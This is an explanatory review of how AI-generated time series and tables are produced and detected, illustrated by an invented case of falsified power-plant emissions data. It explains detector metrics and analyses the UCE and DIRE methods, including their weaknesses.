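# Detecting AI-generated time series, tables and the text that accompanies them

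## Generated numbers, generated text and how a detector is judged

Detecting AI-generated data means working out whether a set of numbers came from a measurement or from a generative model. The numbers may form a time series (a sequence ordered in time, such as hourly temperatures or daily share prices) or a table, such as a list of patients with their ages and test results. Text usually accompanies them, as when a company publishes commentary beside its accounts or a hospital attaches a report to a heart trace. A language model can write that text too, so an investigator may doubt both the numbers and the text.

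Most research on detecting AI output deals with text, images, video and audio. *Detecting Multimedia Generated by Large AI Models* (Lin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) surveys detectors for these media and mixtures of them, but its scheme has no category for numerical data. Research on detecting AI-generated time series is newer, and there is much less of it.

Power-station emissions are a convenient example because money depends on the readings. Most fossil-fuel plants in the United States must monitor their carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide continuously and send the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter (EPA, 2021). Under the country's acid rain programme, each allowance permits one ton of sulphur dioxide, and companies can buy and sell allowances. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that plants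 must measure continuously partly because an allowance holds a consistent value only if every plant's emissions are known accurately.

Suppose the sulphur dioxide monitor at one plant fails for six weeks and nobody reports it. An employee feeds the previous eleven months of readings into a forecasting model and submits its forecast as measurements. The generated figures follow the same daily pattern as the earlier readings. The employee then pastes them into a chatbot and asks for the quarterly commentary, which attributes a slight drop in sulphur dioxide to a change of coal.

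This case is invented, but Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series*, warn of a similar one, in which counterfeit emissions or air-quality figures reproduce real daily and seasonal cycles while hiding pollution spikes. They also point to finance and science, citing the LIBOR scandal of 2012, in which banks manipulated a benchmark interest rate, and the research frauds of Jan Hendrik Schön and Andrew Wakefield. People committed these frauds without large models, so the examples show that the motive exists but are little evidence of how often anyone now uses a model for this purpose.

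### Three ways to generate numbers

The employee in the example used a time series foundation model. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how developers train such a model on a large and varied collection of series, and a user then applies it to a new series by supplying that series' history, with no further fitting. Many of these models work one step at a time. The model uses the history to compute a probability for each possible next value. The software draws one value, adds it to the history and repeats the process, so after a while the model is forecasting from its own earlier output.

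Some newer models predict many values at once instead of going step by step. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Amazon that takes in up to 8,192 past values and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. For hourly data, that is about eleven months of history and six weeks of forecast. The model has 120 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer, and it handles 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. It can also forecast related series together, so a forger could continue all three gases at once and try to preserve the usual relations between them. But Chronos-2 returns quantiles (values below which a stated share of outcomes should fall), not a single path. A forger who filed the middle quantile for every hour would probably produce a suspiciously smooth record. To make it more ragged, the forger would also have to draw values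 at random.

A diffusion model can generate a time series without any history. During training, developers add random noise to real samples and teach a network to remove it. To generate a series, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, refining all the points together until a realistic sample remains. Soi, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift*, treat diffusion and step-by-step generation as the two dominant approaches to generating time series. They add that each available diffusion model for time series learns from a fairly narrow body of data. Someone who wanted fake emissions records from such a model would therefore probably need real ones to train it on, whereas a foundation model comes ready to use.

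Diffusion models also produce whole tables. Tables are awkward because they mix kinds of column, and adding a little noise makes sense for a blood pressure but not for a blood group. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes one way around this, a system called AutoDiff. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a numerical code and can expand the code again, and runs the diffusion process on the codes.

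The third route goes through a computer program. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTS*, train a language model to turn a written description into a short Python function with a list of settings: the length of the series, its trend, its repeating cycle, any local events and the amount of noise. Running the function produces the numbers. In simplified form, the value at time t is

x(t) = trend(t) + cycle(t) + events(t) + noise(t)

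and a last step can rescale the result to a chosen mean and spread. For the power plant, the cycle would have a period of 24 hours and the events might include a dip for two days of maintenance. The noise comes from an ordinary random number generator. No neural network picks the individual values, so a detector built to find the statistical traces of a forecasting model should have little to work with.

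Yuan and colleagues made their first training examples by drawing one set of settings and deriving the description, the program and the series from it, so all three agreed. A forger could use the same method to generate a report's text and figures from one specification, and checking them against each other would then reveal no contradiction.

A system can also generate text from existing numbers. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Time Series Analysis Benefit From Multiple Modalities?*, list systems that write captions for arbitrary series, cardiology reports from heart traces and financial reports from market data. They mention evidence that just prompting a language model for a caption often gives less accurate results. *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025), another survey, finds that researchers often prefer fixed templates with slots for the numbers,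 because language models handle numerical data poorly. Another approach is to draw a chart and have a vision model describe it. Both surveys date from early 2025 and describe the weaknesses of models at that time.

### Generated, false or deceptive

People often confuse three separate questions about data or text: whether a model produced it, whether it is false, and whether anyone used it to deceive. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

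American rules already provide for a broken monitor like the one in the example. The eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, part of the online code of federal regulations, requires a plant that burns fuel during an hour without a valid reading to supply a substitute value. After a short gap, the plant averages the valid hours on either side. After long or frequent gaps, it may have to report the highest concentration the unit could produce, which probably overstates its emissions and gives it a reason to keep the monitor working. EPA found that plants used substitutes for 0.6% of about 181 million operating hours between 2015 and 2019. These values don't mislead anyone, even though no instrument measured them, because every hourly figure carries a code that shows how the plant measured or calculated it. The employee in the example also filled a gap with calculated numbers, but committed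 fraud by presenting them as measurements.

In a contrasting case, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that six oil and gas operators in Colorado would pay about $2 million for filing falsified data on toxic substances at 344 drilling sites. Employees at two consulting firms had allegedly altered laboratory results between 2021 and the summer of 2024. The operators trusted the consultants' data and filed it without knowing it was false, and the state trusted the filings. The article does not mention AI. If the employees changed the figures by hand, even a perfect detector of AI-generated data would not have flagged any of the files.

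People can pass on AI-generated falsehoods through carelessness, without intending to deceive. *AI-Generated Misinformation Undermines Public Opinion Reports in Henan* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes submissions meant to inform government in the Chinese province. The provincial committee of the China Democratic League, a minor political party, reported that several submissions contained cases and data that an AI system had made up and the senders had not checked. The entry's summary is itself machine-written, so its details may be unreliable.

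Much generated data deceives nobody and is not meant to. Hospitals and utilities can share synthetic data in place of records they cannot release. *Privacy-Aware Time Series Synthesis via Public Knowledge Distillation* (2025) presents a system that uses public information to generate series resembling private household data, with a training method that limits how much any one household's records can influence the result. Software testers and the builders of generators also use synthetic data. Ansari and colleagues, for example, trained Chronos-2 partly on artificial series because real collections contain too few examples of several variables moving together. Synthetic data can still mislead if someone claims that a monitor recorded it.

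### Detecting afterwards or marking at the source

One family of methods examines the finished numbers or text. Black-box detection uses the content alone, often with a classifier trained on labelled real and synthetic examples. White-box detection also uses information from inside a generator. Hou and colleagues, for instance, examine the probabilities that a forecasting model computes at each step. With either method, the investigator needs no help from the person who made the data but has to infer its origin from traces that may be faint.

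The other family acts when the data is created. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generator's operator adds to the output and that a holder of the right key can test for. Signed provenance metadata is a record attached to the file that states where the file came from and how it changed, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. Real measurements can carry such records too, and EPA's hourly codes are a simple, unsigned version. The main weakness of both is that an operator can make a false record at the source, for example by entering the code for "measured" beside a forecast. With synthetic data, a forger can pick a generator that leaves no mark, so the absence of one proves little. Legal duties to label AI output mostly concern this second family.

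### Scoring a detector

Most detectors assign each item a score, and the user sets a threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. The table gives invented results from a test on 100 real series and 100 synthetic ones, for one detector at two thresholds and for a rule that flags every series.

| Setting | Synthetic items flagged (of 100) | Real items flagged (of 100) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
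| Moderate threshold | 80 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| Strict threshold | 45 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.616 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags: 80% at the moderate threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real items that it flags by mistake, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are synthetic, or 80 out of 90. F1 combines precision with the TPR, which in this context also goes by the name of recall:

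F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a detector that flags everything as synthetic scores 0.667 on balanced data without being able to tell real from synthetic. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. Flipping a coin for each item gives about 0.5. The strict threshold scores only 0.616, although it catches 45 synthetic series with one false alarm. F1 therefore ranks the useless detector above the strict one, which an investigator would much prefer.

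AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs. If the synthetic item scores higher in 8,900 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that are impractical because they would flag half the real records.

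Results from Soi and colleagues show how far these measures can diverge. They tested DIRE, a method that measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct a given series, on 64-step samples from generators it had not been built for. Averaged over those generators, its F1 was 0.666, almost exactly the score from flagging every series as synthetic. Its AUROC of 0.604 suggests a weak signal, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives it detected none of the synthetic series. Conversely, a trained classifier had an AUROC of only 0.578 on 32-step samples from a generator named Diffusion-TS, yet it detected 19.6% of them at the same 1% limit.

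TPR at 1% FPR is the more useful measure because a false positive usually means suspecting an honest person. EPA's analysis covered 3,963 combustion units. If each filed four honest reports a year, a detector with a 10% FPR would wrongly flag about 1,585 reports a year, and one with a 1% FPR about 159. Even 159 investigations may be too many, and the share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare fabrication is. Estimating TPR at 1% FPR reliably also requires a large test set. With only 100 real series, 1% is a single series, so one odd but honest record can move the threshold and change the reported TPR considerably.

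## Detecting series forecast by large time series models

If the power-plant employee filled the gap with a model's forecast, an investigator could run a similar model over the submitted figures and look for signs that a model generated them. This is white-box detection, and researchers developed most of its methods for text.

### Token probabilities in text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws each new token from those probabilities, so generated text consists largely of tokens that the model rates as likely. People pick unlikely words more often. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens:

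log-likelihood = (1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})]

Here L is the number of tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. A high average suggests that a machine generated the tokens. A similar method uses the actual token's rank, which is its position when the model's candidates are sorted from most to least probable.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their software hides random two-word spans covering 15% of the words, and a separate model fills the gaps. It repeats this up to 100 times and computes

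d = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

DetectGPT then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. Generated text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any change makes it less likely and d is large. Changes to human writing may raise or lower its probability. On news articles generated by a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes a variant that needs less computation because it uses the probabilities of individual tokens instead of scoring every rewritten copy.

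An unknown prompt can mislead a log-likelihood test. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the combination looks improbable and therefore human. Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models:

B = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

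Log-perplexity is the negative log-likelihood, so improbable text scores high. Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other, at each position in the same text. An odd topic raises both but changes their ratio much less. The capybara passage had a ratio of 0.73, well below the 0.901 at which Binoculars starts to classify text as human.

### Why these tests weaken on numbers

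*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) adapted a language model to forecasting by turning numbers into tokens. The model, the predecessor of Chronos-2, divides a series by its mean absolute value and sorts the results into 4,094 equal bins between −15 and +15. Each bin is a token, and the model forecasts one token at a time.

Suppose the plant's sulphur dioxide readings average 200 parts per million (ppm) and vary randomly around their daily pattern with a standard deviation of 15 ppm. One bin is then about 1.5 ppm wide. If the model has learned the noise correctly and the noise follows a normal distribution, the most likely bin has a probability of only about 4%, and the bins beside it are 99.5% as likely. A reading of 201.5 instead of 200 is therefore almost no evidence of where the series came from. Hou and colleagues contrast this with text, where a language model can put most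 of the probability after "I eat an" on a few words such as "apple" and "orange".

A low probability is also ambiguous, because the value may lie in the tail of a narrow distribution or near the middle of a wide one. Ranks carry little information because so many candidates are almost equally likely. The perturbation test, which Hou and colleagues adapted from DetectGPT, replaces 30% of the values with close neighbours, which adds noise to a series that already contains some. If the added noise is much smaller than the existing noise, the score barely changes, and if it is much larger, it hides the pattern. The right amount varies between datasets.

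### The contraction hypothesis

In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Hou and colleagues examined the whole distribution that the model computes instead of the probability of each observed value. Their contraction hypothesis is that these distributions narrow as a model forecasts from its own output, but not for a real series.

The argument starts by splitting a series into a trend and noise:

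X_t = T_t + n_t

The trend T_t covers everything predictable, including daily and seasonal cycles. The noise n_t follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_t². That variance is a weighted average of earlier ones:

σ_t² = α₁σ²_{t−1} + α₂σ²_{t−2} + … + α_lσ²_{t−l}, where the weights α add up to 1

Real noise can therefore grow and shrink, but it has no built-in tendency to die away.

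Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that came next. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's distribution equals the true one, so an ideal model reproduces the distribution of the noise exactly.

Forecasting software often changes that distribution before drawing from it. It can lower the "temperature", which sharpens the peak, or apply top-k sampling, which keeps only the k likeliest values. For a symmetric distribution, both leave the mean alone and reduce the variance. Write M_t for the variance of the model's own distribution and V_t for the variance of the one from which the software draws. Then

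V_t = γM_t

with a sampling factor γ below 1. Hou and colleagues prove that an ideal model's expected forecast error rises with V_t, so people who want accurate forecasts have a reason to keep γ low. An example configuration for Chronos from AdityaLab keeps the 50 likeliest values. For the plant, 50 bins span about 73 ppm, or 2.4 standard deviations on either side of the centre. Cutting off the tails beyond that gives a γ of about 0.9.

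Each drawn value becomes part of the history for the next step, so the reduced variances enter the weighted average:

V_t = γ(α₁V_{t−1} + α₂V_{t−2} + … + α_lV_{t−l})

With a single lag, this becomes V_t = γV_{t−1}, so V_t = γᵗV₀. The table gives the remaining variance as a multiple of the original.

| Steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.6 |
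| 64 | 0.001 | 1 | 446 |

With γ = 0.9, the variance falls to 35% of its initial value after 10 steps and 0.1% after 64. With γ = 1 it stays constant, and with γ above 1 noise eventually dominates the forecast.

The theorem extends this to any number of lags. For an ideal model with γ below 1, the variance falls at every step and approaches zero. In the proof, the solution is a sum of terms, each containing a root of the recursion's characteristic equation raised to the power t. If γ stays below some fixed number less than 1, every root is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so every term approaches zero as t grows.

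The variance therefore approaches zero, but it need not fall at every step. Suppose the noise depends only on the variance two steps earlier, and the real variance alternates between 4 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the forecast variances are 3.6, 0.9, 3.24, 0.81 and so on, rising every second step as they approach zero. Forecasts for a plant whose readings are noisier by day than by night could show the same pattern over a 24-hour cycle.

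Some forecasting models, such as Timer and Time-MoE, return one value per step instead of a distribution. Their training penalises the distance between forecast and outcome. Forecasting the trend without noise minimises expected squared error, so Hou and colleagues treat these models as extreme cases of contraction. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) separately proves that a stable linear forecaster that runs on its own predictions converges to the series' mean, so its output becomes flat as well as free of noise.

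Hou and colleagues also tracked generated and real series over 1,024 steps. In the generated series, the highest probability in the model's distribution rose towards 1, while its variance and entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) fell towards 0. All three stayed fairly stable in the real series.

### The Uncertainty Contraction Estimator

The detector built on this idea, the Uncertainty Contraction Estimator (UCE), works as follows on a series of 64 values:

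1. Take 16 prefixes of the series, starting three-quarters of the way through and adding one value each time.
2. Give each prefix to Chronos and record its probability distribution for the next value.
3. Keep only the bins within 50 of the distribution's mean.
4. Compute one measure of uncertainty on those bins: entropy, −Σ p log p; the maximum probability; or the variance.
5. Average the 16 results. Low entropy, low variance or a high maximum probability suggests that a model generated the series.

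Despite its name, UCE measures the average level of uncertainty near the end of the series, not whether uncertainty is falling. A record that was highly predictable from the start would therefore look just as suspicious as one that became predictable. Hou and colleagues tried other starting points for the average, including one so late that only the final distribution counted. The AUROC stayed stable or improved slightly as the starting point moved later. Since a single distribution cannot show a decline, most of the signal must come from the level.

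UCE needs little computation because it uses so few prefixes. It took 0.47 seconds per series on one graphics processor, compared with about 23 seconds for the adapted DetectGPT, which has to score many altered copies.

### Test results

The main experiment covered 32 datasets from fields such as energy, finance and transport. Chronos was trained on 12 of them but not on the other 20. For each dataset, Hou and colleagues generated 64-step forecasts with the large version of Chronos and compared them with the 64 values that followed. The same model computed the scores. The researchers also adapted ten text detectors, of which DetectLLM-LRR, a ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, performed best.

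| Datasets | Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 used to train Chronos | UCE with entropy | 0.855 | 0.447 |
| | DetectLLM-LRR | 0.815 | 0.324 |
| | Average of the text detectors | 0.670 | 0.118 |
| 20 unseen | UCE with entropy | 0.731 | 0.286 |
| | DetectLLM-LRR | 0.705 | 0.233 |
| | Average of the text detectors | 0.632 | 0.151 |

UCE beat the average text detector clearly but the best one only narrowly, so token probabilities are a weaker signal for numbers than for text, though they still have some use. At a 1% false positive rate, UCE missed more than half of the generated series from familiar datasets and about 71% of those from unfamiliar ("unseen") ones. In both cases the generator was Chronos, and the detector had access to the exact model that produced the series.

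The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With entropy, UCE detected every generated series in a collection of weekly cash-machine withdrawals, with an AUROC of 1.000. On hourly electricity data, perhaps the closest data in the test to a power plant's records, the AUROC was 0.797 but the TPR was only 3.7%. On quarterly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the AUROC was 0.345, so the generated series usually looked more uncertain than the real ones, the opposite of the prediction. On exchange rates, the AUROC was 0.891 with entropy and 0.016 with variance, although both supposedly measure the same contraction.

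Some of these figures are based on very few series. Every TPR for Australian electricity demand is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests about five series of each kind. With five real series, a 1% FPR means no false alarms. Because the results are separate for each dataset, an investigator who wanted to match them would need genuine records from a similar source to set the threshold.

Shorter series are also harder to detect. When Hou and colleagues shortened the series to an average of 24 values, the entropy version's AUROC on familiar datasets fell to 0.751, slightly below the 0.767 of a plain log-rank test, and its TPR fell to 0.264.

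They then tested forecasts from Timer and Time-MoE on nine datasets. Neither model supplies the distributions UCE needs, so they computed the scores with Chronos. Scoring forecasts with a different model is closer to a real investigation, in which nobody knows the generator. The table shows the AUROC with entropy.

| Series length | Timer | Time-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| 192 | 0.771 | 0.890 |
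| 336 | 0.765 | 0.957 |
| 768 for Timer, 720 for Time-MoE | 0.788 | 0.950 |

The theory predicts that longer forecasts should be easier to detect. Results for Time-MoE forecasts fit this prediction, with TPR at 1% FPR rising from 0.320 at the shortest length to 0.561 at the longest. Results for Timer forecasts fit less well, because AUROC was highest at the shortest length and TPR rose only from 0.301 to 0.366. The maximum-probability version of UCE was little better than chance on Timer, with AUROCs between 0.484 and 0.556. Still, one model can detect some forecasts from two others, which is encouraging.

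### Problems with the assumptions

Hou and colleagues accept that real models fall short of the ideal because their training data and size are finite, so the estimated trend drifts away from the true one as a forecast goes on. Once that happens, lower variance no longer guarantees lower error. They argue that forecasters would still benefit from a moderate reduction in variance, because extra randomness rarely corrects a drifting trend. This seems a reasonable explanation of why people might choose a γ below 1, but it doesn't prove that a real model's uncertainty will then shrink. A real model has to infer the noise level from the values it is given, and it may become less certain when its own forecast leads to unfamiliar patterns.

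The sampling factor may not stay constant either. In the plant example, keeping 50 bins gives γ = 0.9 at first. As the distribution narrows, those 50 bins cover more of it, so the cut removes less and γ moves towards 1. Under the theory's other assumptions, the variance after 64 steps would still be a little over 40% of its original value, compared with 0.1% if γ stayed at 0.9. The proof excludes this case by requiring γ to stay below a fixed number less than 1.

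The proofs require noise with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and finite variance, but it need not be exactly normal. In the appendix, Hou and colleagues compare the entropy of real and generated sine waves with several types of noise and report that contraction holds broadly. Emissions data could violate the symmetry condition, since concentrations cannot fall below zero and sudden spikes go in one direction. The variance formula also leaves out the random shocks that standard models of changing volatility include.

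UCE could flag a real series that settles down by itself, such as vibrations that fade after a machine stops or readings that steady when a plant moves from variable to constant output. It could also flag the substitute values that American rules require after a monitor fails, because a plant that reports the same maximum concentration for days files an almost perfectly predictable series. An investigator would have to check the hourly codes to learn why the values repeat.

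### Full sampling and other generators

A forger can also sample from the full distribution, which makes γ equal to 1 and removes the cause of contraction. When Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos pure Gaussian noise, its 80% prediction interval matched the true one, so the model can preserve the spread. Top-k sampling can remove most of it, because 50 bins cover only about 0.3 of a standard deviation when the noise is centred on zero. The software's sampling setting may therefore determine whether there is much to detect.

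Hou and colleagues reply that practical models cannot keep the variance steady because errors accumulate. But accumulated errors could make a forecast noisier as easily as smoother, and Hou and colleagues report no detection test with full sampling.

Averaging may also explain some of the smoothness in their test forecasts. They describe Chronos's method as top-k with median sampling. For its single-value forecasts, Chronos draws 20 possible futures and takes the median at each step. With independent, normally distributed noise, the median of 20 draws has less than a tenth of the variance of one draw. A series of medians would therefore look unusually predictable even if no individual path had contracted. The published results do not separate this effect from contraction, so a forger who submitted a single path might be harder to catch than the averages suggest.

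Research on text also suggests that sampling affects detection. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that truncating sampling to the 50 most likely tokens excludes about 8% of the words human writers choose, and truncating it to 10 excludes about 18%. They argue that this gap between human and machine word choice helps make machine text detectable. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) covers 37 sampling configurations and reports that changing only the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words, could take a detector's AUROC from near-perfect to null.

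Entropy detected machine-generated text poorly in the DetectGPT experiments, where Mitchell and colleagues sampled text from the models' full distributions. Its average AUROC was 0.57 on two collections and 0.38 on a third. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference between text and time series to the nature of the data, but the different sampling methods may explain part of it.

The recursive argument also covers only models that generate a series step by step. Developers still build such models, and *Time Series as Language* (2026) describes a new one that generates tokens in sequence. But Chronos-2, from Ansari and colleagues, predicts many values at once. If a forger submitted its median forecast for every hour, UCE might still flag the smooth result, though not because of recursion. The model in *PathFM* (2026) is a harder case because it generates whole joint trajectories directly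 and so preserves the dependence between successive values. Hou and colleagues leave forecasts made in batches to future work, and diffusion generators need a different test.

None of the reported experiments alters a generated series before testing it, so the results don't show how much alteration would stop UCE from detecting one. The appendix varies the noise in the original sine waves, but not in the finished forecasts. A forger could estimate the usual scatter from the earlier readings and add random numbers with the same variance to the forecast. Chronos would then compute its distributions from a history that looked as noisy as the real one, and its uncertainty would probably rise towards the normal level. Rounding the values, smoothing them or mixing them with real readings could also change the score.

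## Detecting series made by diffusion models

A diffusion model never forecasts from its own earlier output, so the contraction argument doesn't apply to it. In May 2026 Soi and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of detectors for diffusion-generated series. They adapted a white-box method from image forensics and compared it with an ordinary classifier that uses only the numbers.

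### Reconstruction error

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) proposed the white-box method, DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error), for images. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn a sample into noise and back, then measures how much the sample has changed.

A diffusion model learns from samples mixed with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original series and ε is random noise. As t rises, α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the series gradually disappears into the noise. The model's network looks at x_t and estimates the noise in it, written ε̂. From that estimate, software can work out what the clean series should be:

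x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

It then mixes x̂₀ with slightly less of the same noise:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

This procedure, called DDIM, involves no randomness once the starting noise is fixed, so software can also run it in the other direction by mixing in slightly more noise at each step. DIRE uses both directions:

1. Run the procedure backwards from the submitted series x until only noise remains. The model calculates this noise from the series instead of drawing it at random.
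2. Run the procedure forwards from that noise to get a reconstruction, R(x).
3. Compute the squared error at each point, d(x) = (x − R(x))².

A small error suggests that the model generated the series. Suppose three real sulphur dioxide readings of 200, 214 and 197 ppm come back as 201, 206 and 200. The squared errors are 1, 64 and 9, with an average of 24.7. If three forged readings of 200, 205 and 199 come back as 200, 204 and 199, the average is only 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

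Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution the model has learned. The model's samples and reconstructions both come from that distribution, so a sample should be close to its reconstruction. A real record may lie near the distribution but outside it, and reconstructing the record moves it inside. In the example, the model flattened a peak of 214 that it would rarely produce itself.

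DIRE depends on the errors introduced by taking larger steps, and Wang and colleagues used 20 steps by default. With infinitely small steps, both directions would solve the same differential equation, and every series, real or synthetic, would return exactly to its starting point. The errors are probably larger for unfamiliar data, because the network's noise estimates change more from one step to the next, but they occur for synthetic data too. Soi and colleagues found that the errors of real and synthetic series partly overlapped even when the same model had generated the synthetic ones.

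### A classifier on the raw series

The black-box alternative was Disjoint-CNN, an existing convolutional network for classifying time series. Such a network slides short filters along a series and learns which local patterns distinguish the classes. Disjoint-CNN learns patterns over time and patterns across variables in separate steps.

Soi and colleagues used ten datasets with 6 to 862 variables, including electricity demand, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and brain scans. They tested series of 32, 64 and 128 steps from four diffusion generators. SSSD, the oldest of the four, was the known generator. Its model made the reconstructions for DIRE, and its samples were the synthetic examples for training Disjoint-CNN. They used the other three, TSDiff, Diffusion-TS and WaveStitch, to test the detectors under generator shift, when a detector is applied to output from a generator it wasn't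 built for.

| Length | Generator | DIRE: F1 | DIRE: TPR at 1% FPR | Disjoint-CNN: F1 | Disjoint-CNN: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | SSSD (known) | 0.942 | 93.0% | 0.997 | 99.8% |
| | TSDiff | 0.628 | 0% | 0.841 | 76.5% |
| | Diffusion-TS | 0.688 | 0% | 0.717 | 19.6% |
| | WaveStitch | 0.764 | 10.0% | 0.985 | 99.2% |
| 64 | SSSD (known) | 0.934 | 81.7% | 0.999 | 98.6% |
| | TSDiff | 0.666 | 0% | 0.846 | 86.4% |
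| | Diffusion-TS | 0.660 | 0% | 0.715 | 15.7% |
| | WaveStitch | 0.671 | 0% | 0.954 | 81.6% |
| 128 | SSSD (known) | 0.880 | 89.9% | 0.947 | 100% |
| | TSDiff | 0.586 | 0% | 0.637 | 52.7% |
| | Diffusion-TS | 0.583 | 0% | 0.628 | 10.2% |
| | WaveStitch | 0.596 | 2.0% | 0.808 | 73.1% |

Both detectors worked well on SSSD. Under generator shift, Disjoint-CNN's F1 averaged 0.792 and DIRE's 0.649. At a 1% false positive rate, Disjoint-CNN detected 57.2% of the synthetic series on average, whereas DIRE detected about 1.3%.

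### Why reconstruction fails under generator shift

DIRE measures how far a series lies from the distribution of one particular model. If that model is SSSD, the distance is small for a series that SSSD made. But a series from TSDiff lies about as far from SSSD's distribution as a real one does, so SSSD reconstructs both with similar errors. An investigator at the power plant would therefore need the forger's own model or a very similar one.

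Soi and colleagues argue that reconstruction works better for images because large general-purpose generators such as Stable Diffusion can reconstruct the output of many others. *AEROBLADE* (2024) supports this argument. It uses only an image generator's autoencoder, and the one from Stable Diffusion 2 was enough to detect images from Midjourney, a separate commercial generator, almost perfectly. SSSD has no autoencoder to share with other generators, because it works directly on the values of the series.

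The evidence from images is weaker than this contrast suggests. Wang and colleagues reported that DIRE generalised to unseen image generators, using a model called ADM for the reconstructions. *AEROBLADE* re-examined their published data and found that the error maps for real images were JPEG files, while those for synthetic images were PNG files. Converting the synthetic ones to JPEG as well cut the classifiers' accuracy from nearly 100% to about 50%, because they had learned to recognise the file format.

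Later results for autoencoder reconstruction are also uneven. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a version on images from seven generators. The overall AUROC was 0.74 or 0.83, depending on which network compared each image with its reconstruction. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 should have been the easiest, since their generator shares an autoencoder family with the detector, but the AUROC for them ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A general-purpose generator for time series might therefore improve DIRE without making it reliable. DIRE would also still have to run a diffusion model on every item. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists this computation and dependence on the chosen model as the two main limitations of reconstruction methods.

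No general-purpose diffusion model for time series seems close. *GenTS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of generative models for time series, lists general-purpose generators as a direction for future research. *Towards a Unified Generative Model for Scarce Time Series with Domain Experts* (2026) identifies one obstacle: as noise accumulates, series from different fields become indistinguishable, so the noisy input no longer shows whether the model should restore a heartbeat or a share price. Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos handle many kinds of series, but Chronos generates values one time step after another, so there is no diffusion process for DIRE to invert.

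### Checking the scores against a useless detector

Flagging every series as synthetic gives an F1 of 0.667 only if half of them are synthetic, and the published scores suggest that half were. LITE, another classifier in the study, had an F1 of 0.666 and an accuracy of 50.1% on 128-step series from Diffusion-TS, almost exactly what flagging everything would give with an even split. If only 40% of the series had been synthetic, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.571 and an accuracy of 40%.

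DIRE's average F1 of 0.649 under generator shift is worse than the 0.667 obtained by flagging every series as generated. It beat 0.667 in only three of nine tests, once by just 0.004. Soi and colleagues report that Disjoint-CNN's F1 is a 22.1% relative improvement over DIRE's, but DIRE is a weak baseline. The improvement over flagging everything is about 19%. Disjoint-CNN beat that rule in seven of nine tests and lost to it on 128-step series from TSDiff and Diffusion-TS.

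F1 can also make the classifier look worse than it is. On the 128-step TSDiff series, it caught 52.7% of the synthetic series at a 1% false positive rate, even though its F1 of 0.637 makes it look useless. At 64 steps, its AUROC on TSDiff was 0.992, so it ranked almost every synthetic series above almost every real one, but its accuracy was only 77.7%. The threshold was badly placed, and an investigator with genuine records from the same source could correct it.

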